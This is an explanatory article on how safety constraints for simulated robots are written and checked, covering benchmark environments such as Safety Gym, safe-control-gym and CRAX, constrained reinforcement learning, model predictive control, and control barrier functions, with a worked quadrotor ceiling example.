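# How Safety Constraints Are Specified in Simulated Robot Tasks

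## What a safety constraint is in a simulated robot task

A safety constraint in a simulated robot task is a condition on the robot's behaviour that a program can check from the numbers in the simulation, such as a maximum height or a region the robot must not enter. Researchers use these conditions to test methods of safe control. They mostly test in software because a simulated drone can hit a ceiling thousands of times without damaging any equipment. In the resulting papers, "safe" means only that the robot met the conditions written into the simulator.

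Researchers share ready-made tasks, called environments, so that they can compare methods. In OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), one of three robots has to cross or work on a cluttered floor without running into things. Yuan, Hall and colleagues' *safe-control-gym* (2021) provides simple drones and a pole balanced on a cart, along with the equations that govern them, so that control engineers and machine-learning researchers can try the same tasks. Ji, Zhang and colleagues' *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) rebuilt and extended Safety Gym after software it depended on lost support. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues' *CRAX* (June 2026) moved tasks of this kind onto graphics processors, where training runs up to 200 times faster than in comparable older environments.

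### One step of the simulator

A simulation advances in discrete time steps, each usually a small fraction of a second. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard programming interface. The "reset" command puts the robot in a starting state and begins an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. After that, only the "step" command moves the simulation forward. It takes an input, computes the next state from the physics, and returns an observation and a reward.

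The state is the set of numbers that describe the robot at one moment, such as its position and velocity. The input, which machine-learning papers call the action, is the command for one time step, such as a motor thrust. An observation is the part or all of the state that the robot's sensors would pick up. The reward is a number that measures progress on the task. The rule that turns observations into inputs is called a policy if a program learned it and a controller if an engineer designed it.

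Environments for safety research also return a cost signal, a number that reports unsafe behaviour at each step. Safety Gym, introduced in Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, returns the cost in a side dictionary of extra information. By default, the cost is 1 if the robot has just done something unsafe and 0 otherwise. In the sample code on Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* page, cost is a separate output, right after reward.

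An episode can end by termination or truncation, and the difference affects how carefully a robot behaves near the end. An episode terminates when the robot reaches a state that finishes the task, whether by success or failure, and is truncated when time runs out. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car that is about to crash just past the finish line. If the episode terminates at the line, the crash never happens and a learning method has no reason to avoid it. If the episode is truncated there, the method values the last state as though the race continued, so the car learns to cross the line able to keep driving.

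A simple example from safe-control-gym is a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that can move only straight up and down. Its state is its height z and vertical speed v, and its input is the total thrust T of its motors. Its upward acceleration is T/m − g, where m is its mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a mass of 1 kg and g = 9.8 m/s², a thrust of 9.8 newtons exactly balances the drone's weight. The task is to climb to 1.8 m and hover there, and the drone must stay below a ceiling at 2 m. A constraint function is a formula whose value is at most zero when a requirement is met. For the ceiling, it is c(x, u) = z − 2, where x is the state and u is the input.

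Suppose the drone is at 1.9 m and rising at 1.5 m/s, the policy commands 9.8 newtons, and a time step lasts 0.1 seconds. Thrust cancels gravity, so the speed does not change and the drone rises by 0.15 m. The simulator returns an observation (height 2.05 m, speed 1.5 m/s) and a reward. If the reward is minus the squared distance from the target height, it equals −(0.25)², or −0.0625. The simulator also returns a cost of 1, because the constraint function now equals 0.05. The ceiling exists only as a line of code that compares z with 2, so the drone can pass through it. Many of the dangers in these environments are also simulated without a physical barrier. For example, the "hazards" in Safety Gym are circles on the floor with no physical substance, and the robot incurs cost while it drives over them.

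### Two traditions

The methods compared on these tasks come from reinforcement learning and control theory, two fields with different practices. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) defines reinforcement learning as optimal control when the dynamics are unknown. He imagines a control engineer objecting that control theory has always dealt with such systems, but observes that the two communities still barely overlap.

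In control theory, an engineer models the drone with equations of motion, which may be inaccurate, and builds the ceiling into the controller before the first flight. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy starts with more or less random control inputs, and the learning method makes the ones that worked well more frequent. The policy usually isn't given the equations or the ceiling's height, so it has to learn where the ceiling is by flying to where the cost signal switches from 0 to 1. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes a tradeoff in which control offers guarantees for known operating conditions, while reinforcement learning adapts readily to new situations but gives up formal guarantees.

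### Learning under a limit on cost

Most work on safe reinforcement learning states its problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of inputs, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each input, and a reward. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with a threshold. Ray and colleagues use this version in their experiments:

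maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t, and T is the last step of the episode. E stands for the average over everything random: the starting state, the policy's own choices and any randomness in the physics. The cost threshold d is the total cost per episode that still counts as safe, and a person chooses it. If every step above the ceiling costs 1 and d is 25, a drone policy qualifies when its episodes average at most 25 steps above 2 m. (The letter c does double duty in this literature. The constraint function c(x, u) came out at 0.05 in the example above, and the cost c_t at 1.)

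Some definitions, including those of Tomilin and colleagues and Ji and colleagues, multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, so later violations count less. At γ = 0.99, a step above the ceiling has a weight of 1 at the start of the episode and about 0.37 a hundred steps later. Reported results often omit the discount. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, use it to define their problem but report undiscounted totals averaged over 128 test episodes.

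A threshold lets the designer state the desired level of safety directly and leaves the size of the penalty to the algorithm. If the designer instead subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation, they have to choose its size themselves. Ray and colleagues object that a designer cannot tell, before training, which size will produce which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the policy learns to accept the violations, and if it is too large, the policy may learn nothing.

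Most of these comparisons build on **proximal policy optimization (PPO)**, a policy-gradient learning method from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues' *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The policy is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over control inputs, so the drone in a given state sometimes pushes a little harder and sometimes a little less. PPO runs the policy for a batch of steps and estimates each input's advantage A, meaning how much better things went than the policy's average from that state. It then adjusts the network so that inputs with a positive advantage become more likely. Big adjustments tend to ruin the policy, so PPO caps how much any one of them can raise its objective. If ρ is the ratio of an input's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the batch average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and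 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, once a good input has become 20 per cent more likely, making it even more likely doesn't raise the objective further until the next batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the paper reports 0.82 with this cap and −0.39 with no restraint on the adjustments.

That formula doesn't include cost, so plain PPO will fly through the ceiling whenever doing so increases its reward. Ray et al. and Tomilin et al. both include PPO for this reason, to measure how much reward a policy can collect by ignoring safety.

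**Lagrangian methods** incorporate the threshold d through a penalty whose weight, λ, changes during training. With J_r and J_c for the average total reward and cost per episode, they look for the policy that maximises J_r − λ(J_c − d), while adjusting λ, which cannot go below zero, to minimise the same expression. In practice, λ rises after a batch whose average cost is above d and falls after one whose average is below it. With a threshold of 25 and a step size of 0.01 for λ, a batch that averages a cost of 40 raises λ by 0.01 × (40 − 25) = 0.15, and a later batch that averages 20 lowers it by 0.05. OpenAI explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes the fine at the outset, while constrained reinforcement learning fixes an acceptable collision rate and raises the fine until the car meets it. PPO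 with λ adjusted in this way is called PPO-Lagrangian. Because λ is updated from measured cost, it responds only to violations that have already happened.

### Controllers built from a model

The **linear quadratic regulator (LQR)** is about the simplest controller that can be derived from a model. It assumes that the next state is a linear function of the current state and input, apart from random disturbances, and it minimises the sum over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The designer chooses the matrices Q and R to weight errors in the state against effort in the input. For long horizons, Recht gives the solution u = −Kx, where K is a fixed matrix calculated from the model, Q and R by standard algebra. For the drone, with height measured from the target and thrust from the hovering value, this becomes T = 9.8 − k₁(z − 1.8) − k₂v. If both gains are 2, the drone at 1.9 m and rising at 1.5 m/s gets 9.8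 − 0.2 − 3.0 = 6.6 newtons. The thrust would be the same with a ceiling at 20 m, because the formula doesn't include the ceiling's height. The designer can change Q and R to get a gentler climb, but then has to check whether the drone stays under 2 m.

**Model predictive control (MPC)** does include the constraint explicitly. At every time step, the controller uses its model to plan a short sequence of inputs, such as the next 20 thrusts, that does the task as well as possible while satisfying a set of inequalities. In this task they would be z ≤ 2 at each of the 20 predicted steps, often with an extra condition on the last step so that the plan doesn't end in a state where later violations are unavoidable. The controller applies only the first thrust, reads the new state and solves the whole problem again. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthesis of Model Predictive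 Control and Reinforcement Learning* that from some states no plan satisfies every inequality, so the solver returns no solution. Many engineers therefore let the plan violate a constraint but penalize the violation heavily.

The same survey notes that MPC can guarantee its constraints only relative to its model. If the model has the drone weighing 1.1 kg, the controller will calculate that 10.78 newtons of thrust will hold the drone still. That thrust would accelerate the actual 1 kg drone upwards at 0.98 m/s².

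### Two meanings of "cost"

In control engineering, "cost" is the quantity that LQR and MPC minimise, and it measures how badly the task is going. In safe reinforcement learning, the reward measures task performance and "cost" measures unsafe behaviour. A reader who moves from one literature to the other can easily mistake a table of task performance for a table of safety.

In reinforcement learning, "cost" here means a safety signal, while in control it means the quantity a controller minimises. A drone parked on the floor never goes near the ceiling, so its cost in the first sense is zero. But it is also 1.8 m from where it should be, so a control engineer who penalises squared distance would record a cost of 3.24 at every step. Brunke and colleagues use both meanings in one review, writing "cost function" for the task and "constraint cost" for safety. Yuan and colleagues convert between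 the two conventions by setting the reward equal to the negative of the control cost. Reiter and colleagues mention that the control cost can also include the constraint, by assigning an infinite value to forbidden states. From here on, "cost" means only the safety signal, and the quantity that a controller minimises is its "control objective".

### What "zero violations" refers to

Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem statement. Safety scores, too, reflect only what that statement includes. In the first-level Goal tasks of Safety Gym, the robot incurs no cost for hitting a vase in the room. The same is true of the pillar in the first-level Push tasks. A robot that hits the vase in every episode but avoids the hazards finishes with a total cost of zero, and a paper could truthfully report that it committed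 no violations.

The specification also includes the required degree of compliance. Suppose the drone spends 20 steps above 2 m on every flight. In safe-control-gym, the constraint function must be at most zero at every step, so each flight has 20 violations. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its average cost per episode stays below 25, so at a cost of 1 per step, the same drone's policy is safe. Both results also depend on what z measures. In safe-control-gym, z is the height of the drone's centre of mass. If the rotors sit 5 cm above that point, the drone would already be touching a real 2 m ceiling at z = 1.97, where the constraint function is still negative and the cost is still zero.

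## Writing bounds on states and inputs

A task can have several constraints, each with its own constraint function. With cʲ for the j-th of them, Yuan and colleagues require

cʲ(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0 for every j and every time step i from 1 to L,

where xᵢ and uᵢ are the state and input at step i, and L is the number of steps in the episode. One step with a positive value breaks the constraint, however small the value is. Brunke and colleagues use a slightly more general version, in which the function can also change over time and depend on random disturbances.

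Optimisation software often follows the same sign convention. The csnlp toolkit for setting up optimisation problems, for example, stores inequalities as expressions that must be at most zero, so an engineer can usually move a constraint from a simulator to an optimiser without rewriting it. Reversing the sign puts a lower limit in this form, so z ≥ 0.2 becomes 0.2 − z ≤ 0.

Some safety requirements can't be written this way. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a distinction between explicit constraints, which have a formula that a program can evaluate, and implicit ones, which don't. The drone's ceiling is explicit because a program can check it by subtracting 2 from z. The review's example of an implicit constraint is a limit on the probability that the robot will crash at a given step.

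### Bounded, linear and quadratic constraints

Users of safe-control-gym can write constraints in three forms, and can apply them to the state, the input or both.

A **bounded constraint** gives each variable a lower and an upper limit. REx Lab, a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon, uses an equivalent form in which either limit can be infinite, which is useful when only some variables need limits. For instance, in the first level of CRAX's Circle task, the robot has to stay between −1.125 and 1.125 on the x axis but can move any distance along y.

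A **linear constraint** has the form Ax − b ≤ 0, where A is a matrix and each row is one inequality. For the drone, x = (z, v). To keep it between the floor and the ceiling, 0 ≤ z ≤ 2, the designer needs two rows:

- Ceiling: the row of A is (1, 0) and the entry of b is 2, which gives z − 2 ≤ 0.
- Floor: the row of A is (−1, 0) and the entry of b is 0, which gives −z ≤ 0.

The second number in each row of A is zero because neither limit involves speed. At two states from the flight described earlier, the rows evaluate as follows.

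| State (z, v) | Ceiling row | Floor row | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.9, 1.5) | −0.1 | −1.9 | Both constraints met |
| (2.05, 1.5) | 0.05 | −2.05 | Ceiling constraint broken |

The sign shows whether the drone has met the constraint, but the size of a violation depends on the constraint's scaling and units. Here 0.05 means 5 cm. If the designer multiplied the ceiling row by 100, the violation would become 5 without changing the allowed heights. Sizes in different units aren't comparable either. With a speed limit of 1 m/s, the drone would break that constraint by 0.5 in both states, but that doesn't make its speeding ten times worse than flying 5 cm above the ceiling.

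Linear constraints can also combine variables. If the drone's height z and vertical velocity v must satisfy z + 0.5v ≤ 2, the drone has to climb more slowly as it nears the ceiling, and at 1.9 m it can rise at no more than 0.2 m/s. Separate limits on z and v can't describe the same set of states.

A **quadratic constraint** has a curved boundary and is usually written xᵀPx − b ≤ 0, where P is a matrix. Suppose a drone that can also move sideways must stay within 1 m of a central point. Its position relative to that point must satisfy x² + z² − 1 ≤ 0, where x is now the horizontal distance. At (0.8, 0.8) the left side equals 0.28, so the drone is out of bounds, although a bounded constraint of ±1 on each coordinate would allow this position.

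To keep a robot out of a circle, the designer reverses the inequality. REx Lab's toolbox includes the constraint (x − x_c)² + (y − y_c)² ≥ r² for a circle of radius r centred at (x_c, y_c). This form suits the circular hazards of Safety Gym, but it makes planning harder because the permitted region has a hole in it. A controller has to choose which way to go around the hole, and a plan halfway between two good routes may pass through the hazard.

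### Configuration files, reset and step

A user of safe-control-gym sets constraints in a configuration file, a text file that the program reads when it creates the environment. Yuan and colleagues print a sample for the cart-pole, whose state is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The sample specifies the constraint's form (bounded), the constrained variable (the state), lower limits of −1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.05, and upper limits of 1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05. The file also sets the disturbances and how often the controller acts, so another group can rerun the experiment under the same conditions.

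At reset, the environment returns the constraints, equations of motion, control objective, initial state and target. It returns them as expressions in CasADi, an open-source package for symbolic mathematics and optimisation. A symbolic expression keeps the formula z − 2, not only its current value, so a program can evaluate it at any height z and calculate its slope.

Model predictive control depends on this. While the drone is still at 1.5 m, the controller has to determine whether a plan that reaches 2.05 m is acceptable and, if not, how much to lower it. A cost signal of 0 or 1 is much less useful because it doesn't change until the drone has crossed the ceiling.

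At reset, the environment returns the constraint formulas in its dictionary of extra information, under "symbolic_constraints". At each step, it returns their current values under "constraint_values", along with a true-or-false entry called "constraint_violation". For the drone at 2.05 m, the values would be 0.05 and −2.05, and "constraint_violation" would be true. The entry names come from the instructions for a 2022 drone contest built on safe-control-gym, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms' *IROS 2022 Safe Robot Learning Competition* page.

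These checks take little computing time. In a test by Yuan and colleagues, the simulated quadrotor ran at 9.28 times real time without constraints or disturbances and at 7.62 times with both. The cart-pole slowed from 24.73 to 22.39 times real time.

### Why a simulator can enforce only the input bound

Bounds on states and bounds on inputs are written the same way, but they behave differently in a simulator because the policy sets the input directly, while the physics determines the state.

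Suppose the drone's motors can produce at most 15 newtons, and the policy commands 20. The simulator can replace 20 with 15 before it calculates the motion. This is called clipping, and it keeps the thrust within its bound whatever the policy commands.

The simulator can't treat height the same way. If it replaced 2.05 m with 2 m, it would move the drone without any force acting on it. It could include a solid ceiling, just as CRAX makes some of its obstacles solid, but then the safety requirement would be not to touch the ceiling, and the drone could still violate that. Brunke and colleagues note that in practice input constraints are typically hard, meaning they always hold, while state constraints may be soft. If the drone is rising too fast for its motors to stop it in time, the input limit makes it impossible to respect the height bound.

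Some environments end the episode when the robot breaks a state bound. CRAX normally does this when the height of its humanoid robot's torso leaves the range from 1 to 2 m, which usually means that the robot has fallen. This limits the robot to one violation per episode but does not prevent that violation.

Input bounds are often part of the environment's declared input range. In Safety-Gymnasium, each number in an input lies between −1 and 1. The continuous cart-pole in MASA-Safe-RL, a library of safe-learning tasks, uses the same range and multiplies the input by 10, so the force on the cart lies between −10 and 10. The library's other cart-pole allows only two inputs, a full push left and a full push right, so they don't need clipping.

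Clipping complicates the reporting of violations. If the simulator checks T ≤ 15 after clipping, the drone can't violate it, but if it checks the original command of 20 newtons, the same flight has a violation. Safe-control-gym can also add noise to the input between the controller and the robot, so a command of 14.9 newtons with a disturbance of 0.3 becomes 15.2, which exceeds the limit. Yuan and colleagues' paper doesn't specify which of these values the simulator checks, so "no input violations" could mean either that the controller respected the limit or that the simulator enforced it by clipping.

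An input constraint can also be stricter than the hardware limit. A designer might want to keep thrust below 12 newtons to spare the motors, although they can produce 15. If the simulator clips only at 15, a policy can break the 12-newton constraint just as it can break a state bound.

### Clipping, squashing and penalising inputs

A learned policy often draws its inputs from a Gaussian distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, so some draws will fall outside any range the environment allows.

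With clipping, the policy can still sample an action beyond the limit, but the simulator applies the limit instead. If the upper limit is 1, sampled values of 1.5 and 3 both become 1, so the robot moves identically and its motion gives the learning method no information about which value was better.

With **squashing**, the policy passes its draw through a smooth function such as tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1. A draw of 0.5 becomes 0.46, a draw of 1.5 becomes 0.91 and a draw of 3 becomes 0.995. Larger draws still produce larger inputs, but the differences shrink near the limits, and the policy never reaches full power.

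A designer can also discourage large inputs, without limiting them, by subtracting a multiple of the sum of their squares from the reward. CRAX uses a multiple of 0.01 in its Height task and 0.5 in its Lift task. With every motor at full power, the 17-motor humanoid in Height would lose 0.17 per step, and the 12-motor spider in Lift would lose 6.

A safety filter changes a proposed input as little as possible to keep the robot within its constraints. Some methods penalise the policy according to the size of the filter's correction. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) objects that this size may be a poor guide to the danger, since a small correction just under the ceiling can matter more than a large one near the floor. The penalty is also only a soft constraint, like any other penalty on the reward.

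The choice between clipping and squashing can affect published scores. Tomilin and colleagues tested how closely CRAX reproduces Safety-Gymnasium by training PPO-Lagrangian on the same task in both. The four-legged Ant robot had to run forward while keeping its speed below 2.62 m/s. In each version, they trained for 2 million steps with ten random seeds and a cost threshold of 25.

At the start of training, the average episode reward was near −10 in CRAX and near −175 in Safety-Gymnasium. CRAX squashes its inputs into a bounded range. The Safety-Gymnasium setup used OmniSafe, a library of learning methods, which sends unbounded Gaussian draws to the simulator. The simulator clips these draws at the motors, but the reward's penalty on large inputs is calculated from the unclipped values. If a draw is 3 and the limit is 1, the motor receives 1, but the penalty is nine times what it would be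 for an input of 1.

If the draws have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their average square is 1. It falls to about 0.52 if the program clips the draws before squaring them, and to about 0.39 if it squashes them. On average, a penalty on the raw draws is therefore roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large as a penalty on what the motors receive.

The gap closed as training went on, and both versions ended with a reward close to 3,000 and a cost that oscillated around 25. CRAX reached its plateau after about 1 million steps, compared with about 1.9 million for Safety-Gymnasium, and exceeded the cost threshold by less. These later differences can't be credited to squashing, because the two setups also handled ground contact differently and used different network sizes and optimiser settings. Tomilin and colleagues attribute only the starting gap to the treatment of inputs, and this is their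 interpretation of the curves, since they didn't rerun one setup with only the squashing changed.

### Noise, sampling and rounding

The definition c(x, u) ≤ 0 does not specify which x to use, when to check the constraint, or how exactly the inequality must hold, so whoever implements it has to decide.

**True and measured state.** In safe-control-gym, users can add noise to the controller's observations. The sample cart-pole configuration adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and limits the pole's angular velocity to ±0.05. If the pole is perfectly still, a check on the true state would find no violations, but the controller's reading of the angular velocity would be outside the bound about 32 per cent of the time, or 16 times a second at the sample's 50 readings per second.

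Errors can also hide violations. With the same noise on its height reading, a drone at 2.02 m would appear to be below the ceiling about a third of the time. Yuan and colleagues don't specify whether the constraint check uses the true or the noisy state. The true state is better for judging safety because a violation depends on the drone's actual height, but it is available only in simulation, since every check on a real robot relies on some measurement.

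A controller can allow for noise by leaving a margin. If it keeps the reading below 1.9 m, the sensor has to be wrong by two standard deviations before the drone is actually above 2 m. Brunke and colleagues describe a similar approach to model errors, in which robust model predictive control plans with tighter constraints than the real ones. The drawback of a margin is that the drone can't use the last few centimetres of permitted space.

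The constraints may also be uncertain. In the harder levels of the 2022 contest, the organisers moved the obstacles and gates at random. The controller started with only their nominal positions, so it could satisfy every constraint it had been given and still hit an obstacle or gate. It received the exact position of the next gate once the drone was within 0.45 m.

A robot can violate a bound between checks by leaving the permitted region and returning before the next check. For example, if a drone is exactly at its height limit at two successive checks and its motors are off in between, it rises for half the interval and falls for the other half. It peaks at gΔt²/8 above the limit, where g is gravitational acceleration and Δt is the time between checks. This is about 12 mm for checks every 0.1 seconds and 0.5 mm for checks every 0.02 seconds.

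Those numbers are small because gravity limits how sharply the drone can turn back. Narrow obstacles are a bigger problem. CRAX's Ant receives a new input every 0.05 seconds, and at its speed limit of 2.62 m/s it moves 13 cm in that time. The centre of its body could therefore cross a 10 cm wide strip without being inside it at any check.

More frequent checks make it less likely that a violation between checks will be missed. In safe-control-gym's sample configuration, the physics runs at 1,000 steps per second and the controller at 50, so the environment returns one set of constraint values for every 20 physics steps. The trajectory-planning library openscvx has the same gap because it enforces constraints only at separate points along the path by default, according to its manual page *Constraints*.

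**Numerical tolerance.** Computers round decimals, so a drone hovering exactly at a 2 m limit may have a constraint value of 0.0000000000000004 instead of 0. Optimisation programs, such as the Python library CVXPY, therefore accept violations up to a small tolerance. A similar check in R, documented in *constr_value function* (2024), has a default tolerance of 10⁻⁸, which is 10 nanometres for a height in metres. Dakota's *constraint_tolerance* page gives a default of 10⁻³, or 1 millimetre, for one family of optimisers.

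This matters most for controllers that plan right up to the boundary. If a drone's target is above a 2 m ceiling, the best it can do is hover at 2 m. If its optimiser accepts a plan at 2.0005 m and the simulator checks z ≤ 2 strictly, the drone can record a violation at each of 1,000 steps without ever being more than half a millimetre too high. A drone that rises 30 cm above the ceiling for three steps would record only three violations.

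Some designers write a tolerance into the constraint. The Air Hockey Challenge's *Constraints* page describes a simulated robot arm that must keep its mallet at table height. Since no program can hold that height exactly, the constraint allows a small range around it.

### Which environments provide the formulas

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-control-gym with three other suites: Safety Gym; DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, in which an agent moves around a grid; and Google's Real-World RL Suite, which adds constraints and disturbances to standard robot tasks. Those three had state constraints, but none had input constraints or symbolic formulas. The table below adds later environments. "Range only" means that inputs have a permitted range but the environment doesn't evaluate it as a safety constraint.

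| Environment | State constraints | Input constraints | Access to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) | Yes | No | No |
| Safety Gym (2019) | Yes | No | No, costs only |
| Real-World RL Suite (2020) | Yes | No | No |
| safe-control-gym (2021) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in CasADi |
| Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | Yes, as costs | Range only | No, costs only |
| Air Hockey Challenge | Yes | Yes, on commanded joint positions and speeds | Yes, as functions with their slopes |
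| MASA-Safe-RL | Yes, through labels on states | Range only in cart-pole | Logical rules about the labels |
| CRAX (2026) | Yes, as costs | Range only | No, costs only |

Unlike the rest, MASA-Safe-RL uses a program to attach labels to each state, such as "above the ceiling", and the user writes rules about the labels. The rules can be in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, so a user can require the drone to reach its target without ever going above the ceiling. A label has no slope for an optimiser to follow, so the optimiser still needs the formula that determines the label.

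The formulas are no easier to get in newer environments. When Tomilin and colleagues compared benchmarks in 2026, their table had columns for safety, graphics processors and 3D physics, but none for input constraints or symbolic access. An engineer running model predictive control on CRAX can find the limits in the paper, such as a maximum height of 1.30 m for the humanoid in the first level of the Height task, and write h − 1.30 ≤ 0 by hand. They would also have to supply a model of the humanoid, which has 17 motors. Tomilin and colleagues left model-based methods for future work.

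## When a robot inside its bounds can no longer stay there

The ceiling constraint z − 2 ≤ 0 depends only on the drone's height at one moment. Some states satisfy it but lead to a violation whatever the motors do next, because a moving drone needs room to stop.

Suppose the drone is at 1.5 m and rising at 4 m/s. Its rotors can only push upwards, so the quickest way to stop it is to cut the thrust to zero. Gravity then takes 9.8 m/s off its speed every second. An object rising at speed v against gravity alone climbs a further v²/(2g) before it stops, which here is 16/19.6, or 0.82 m, so the drone peaks at 2.32 m. It is within its bounds when the motors stop, but it crosses the ceiling about 0.15 seconds later and spends about half a second above it.

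To stop in time, the drone needs v²/(2g) ≤ 2 − z. The largest upward speed from which it can recover is therefore

v = √(2g(2 − z)).

The maximum safe upward speed is 3.13 m/s at a height of 1.5 m and 1.4 m/s at 1.9 m. The drone in the first worked example was at 1.9 m and rising at 1.5 m/s when its policy commanded 9.8 newtons of thrust. Zero thrust would have made the violation smaller, but the drone would still have peaked about 1.5 cm above the ceiling.

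The floor sets a similar limit on falling speed, but this one depends on the motors. If they produce at most 15 newtons, a 1 kg drone can accelerate upwards at 5.2 m/s², so at a height of 1 m it can be falling at up to √(2 × 5.2 × 1), or 3.2 m/s, and still stop in time. With 12-newton motors, the limit would be 2.1 m/s. A tighter bound on the input leaves fewer recoverable states, even if the bounds on height stay the same.

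### Invariant safe sets

An invariant safe set is a set of states within the bounds where the robot can stay indefinitely using some choice of allowed inputs. The drone's largest invariant safe set contains every state with a height between 0 and 2 m and a speed within the two limits above. From any of these states, the drone can brake and then hover. The set of allowed states is larger because it doesn't limit speed.

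*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) calls a set forward invariant if the robot never leaves it under a given policy, and control invariant if some allowed input can always keep the robot inside. At 1.5 m and climbing at 2.5 m/s, the drone can still stop below the ceiling, since it needs only 0.32 m, but a policy that holds hovering thrust will take it through the ceiling 0.2 seconds later.

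One way to find the largest set is to score each state by the worst violation that will occur if the robot behaves as safely as possible from then on. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses this definition. The drone's score is 0.32 at 1.5 m and 4 m/s, and −0.18 at the same height and 2.5 m/s. The set consists of all states with a score of zero or less. In other states, the method ignores reward and tries to minimize the violation.

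*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead starts with the states that are safe now, then keeps those from which the robot can stay safe for one more step, then for two, and so on. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the drone's state at 1.5 m and 4 m/s is kept in the first round, because zero thrust takes it to 1.85 m. It is removed in the second, because even zero thrust takes it to 2.10 m, which is out of bounds. The sets shrink towards the set of states from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely.

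For simple robots, a shortcut is to simulate the safest possible behaviour and check whether it keeps the robot within its bounds. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) simulates a vehicle near a hazard braking as hard as possible and turning away as sharply as possible. The test is exact only if no other behaviour is safer; otherwise, it rejects some states that the robot could have recovered from.

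The general method in control theory is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from the states that break a constraint to find every state from which the robot cannot avoid reaching them, usually on a grid. With 100 values per variable, the vertical drone needs 10,000 grid points, but a robot with ten state variables needs 10²⁰, which is why most of the methods below exist.

### Control barrier functions

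A control barrier function is a formula h(x) that is at least zero inside an invariant safe set and negative outside it. The robot has to choose inputs for which

dh/dt ≥ −κh,

where κ is a positive number chosen by the designer. Far from the edge of the set, h is large and the robot can approach the edge quickly. At the edge, h is zero and must not fall any further. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give a more general version with an increasing function of h in place of κh.

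The distance to the ceiling, 2 − z, seems the obvious choice for h, but it doesn't work. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't include the thrust, so no command can change it at that instant. Ames and colleagues solve this by choosing an evasive manoeuvre, following it through the model, and setting h to the smallest margin along the way. If the manoeuvre is to cut the thrust, the smallest margin for a rising drone is at its peak:

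h = 2 − z − v²/(2g).

(A drone that is level or falling is already at its highest point, so h is simply 2 − z.) The condition h ≥ 0 is the speed limit from the stopping-distance calculation. Since height changes at rate v and speed at rate T/m − g,

dh/dt = −v − (v/g)(T/m − g) = −vT/(mg).

The gravity terms cancel. With the motors off, h stays the same all the way up, and any thrust uses up some of the margin. Putting this into the barrier condition gives a limit on thrust:

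T ≤ κ·h·mg/v.

At 1.5 m and 2.5 m/s, h is 0.5 − 0.319, or 0.181 m. With κ = 5 per second, the limit is 5 × 0.181 × 9.8/2.5, or about 3.5 newtons. A safety filter based on this h reduces a policy's command of 15 newtons to 3.5 and leaves a command of 2 newtons unchanged. For a robot with several motors, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the input closest to the policy's command that meets the condition.

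A smaller κ makes the drone brake earlier. In this state, the thrust limit is 1.4 newtons at κ = 2 and 14.2 newtons at κ = 20. If the controller holds a thrust of 14.2 newtons for a 0.1-second step, the drone will end the step outside the invariant set. The derivation assumed that thrust can change continuously. In the discrete-time version that Schoellig and colleagues describe, the condition limits how much h can decrease in one step.

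The filter can't rescue a drone that is already outside the set. At 1.5 m and 4 m/s, h is −0.32, and with κ = 5 the formula requires a thrust of −3.9 newtons, which the rotors can't produce.

Barrier functions are hard to construct for complicated robots, and a poor choice can be too strict or too lax. For limits on position, Ames and colleagues also describe limiting the speed to a fixed multiple of the remaining distance. A multiple of 2 gives v ≤ 2(2 − z), which is the linear constraint z + 0.5v ≤ 2 from the previous section. This is safe for the drone but allows only 1 m/s at 1.5 m, where the drone could still stop in time from 3.13 m/s. A multiple of 10 allows 5 m/s at the same point, which is too fast for the drone to stop before the limit.

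### Terminal sets, tightened constraints and slack

In model predictive control, a plan can satisfy every constraint and still end in a state from which a violation is unavoidable. Suppose the drone is at 1 m and rising at 3 m/s, and its controller plans ten steps of 0.02 seconds. If the controller minimizes only the squared distance from the 1.8 m target, the best plan is full thrust throughout. The drone ends the plan at 1.70 m, well below the ceiling, but rising at 4.04 m/s. At that height, it can recover from at most 2.41 m/s. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found the same problem in its experiments, where some states led to no violation within a ten-step horizon but made a later one inevitable.

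Engineers prevent this by requiring the plan's last predicted state to lie in a terminal set, an invariant safe set in which a simple controller can keep the robot. If the model is accurate, this also guarantees that the next planning problem has a solution, because the planner can reuse the rest of the old plan and add one input from the simple controller.

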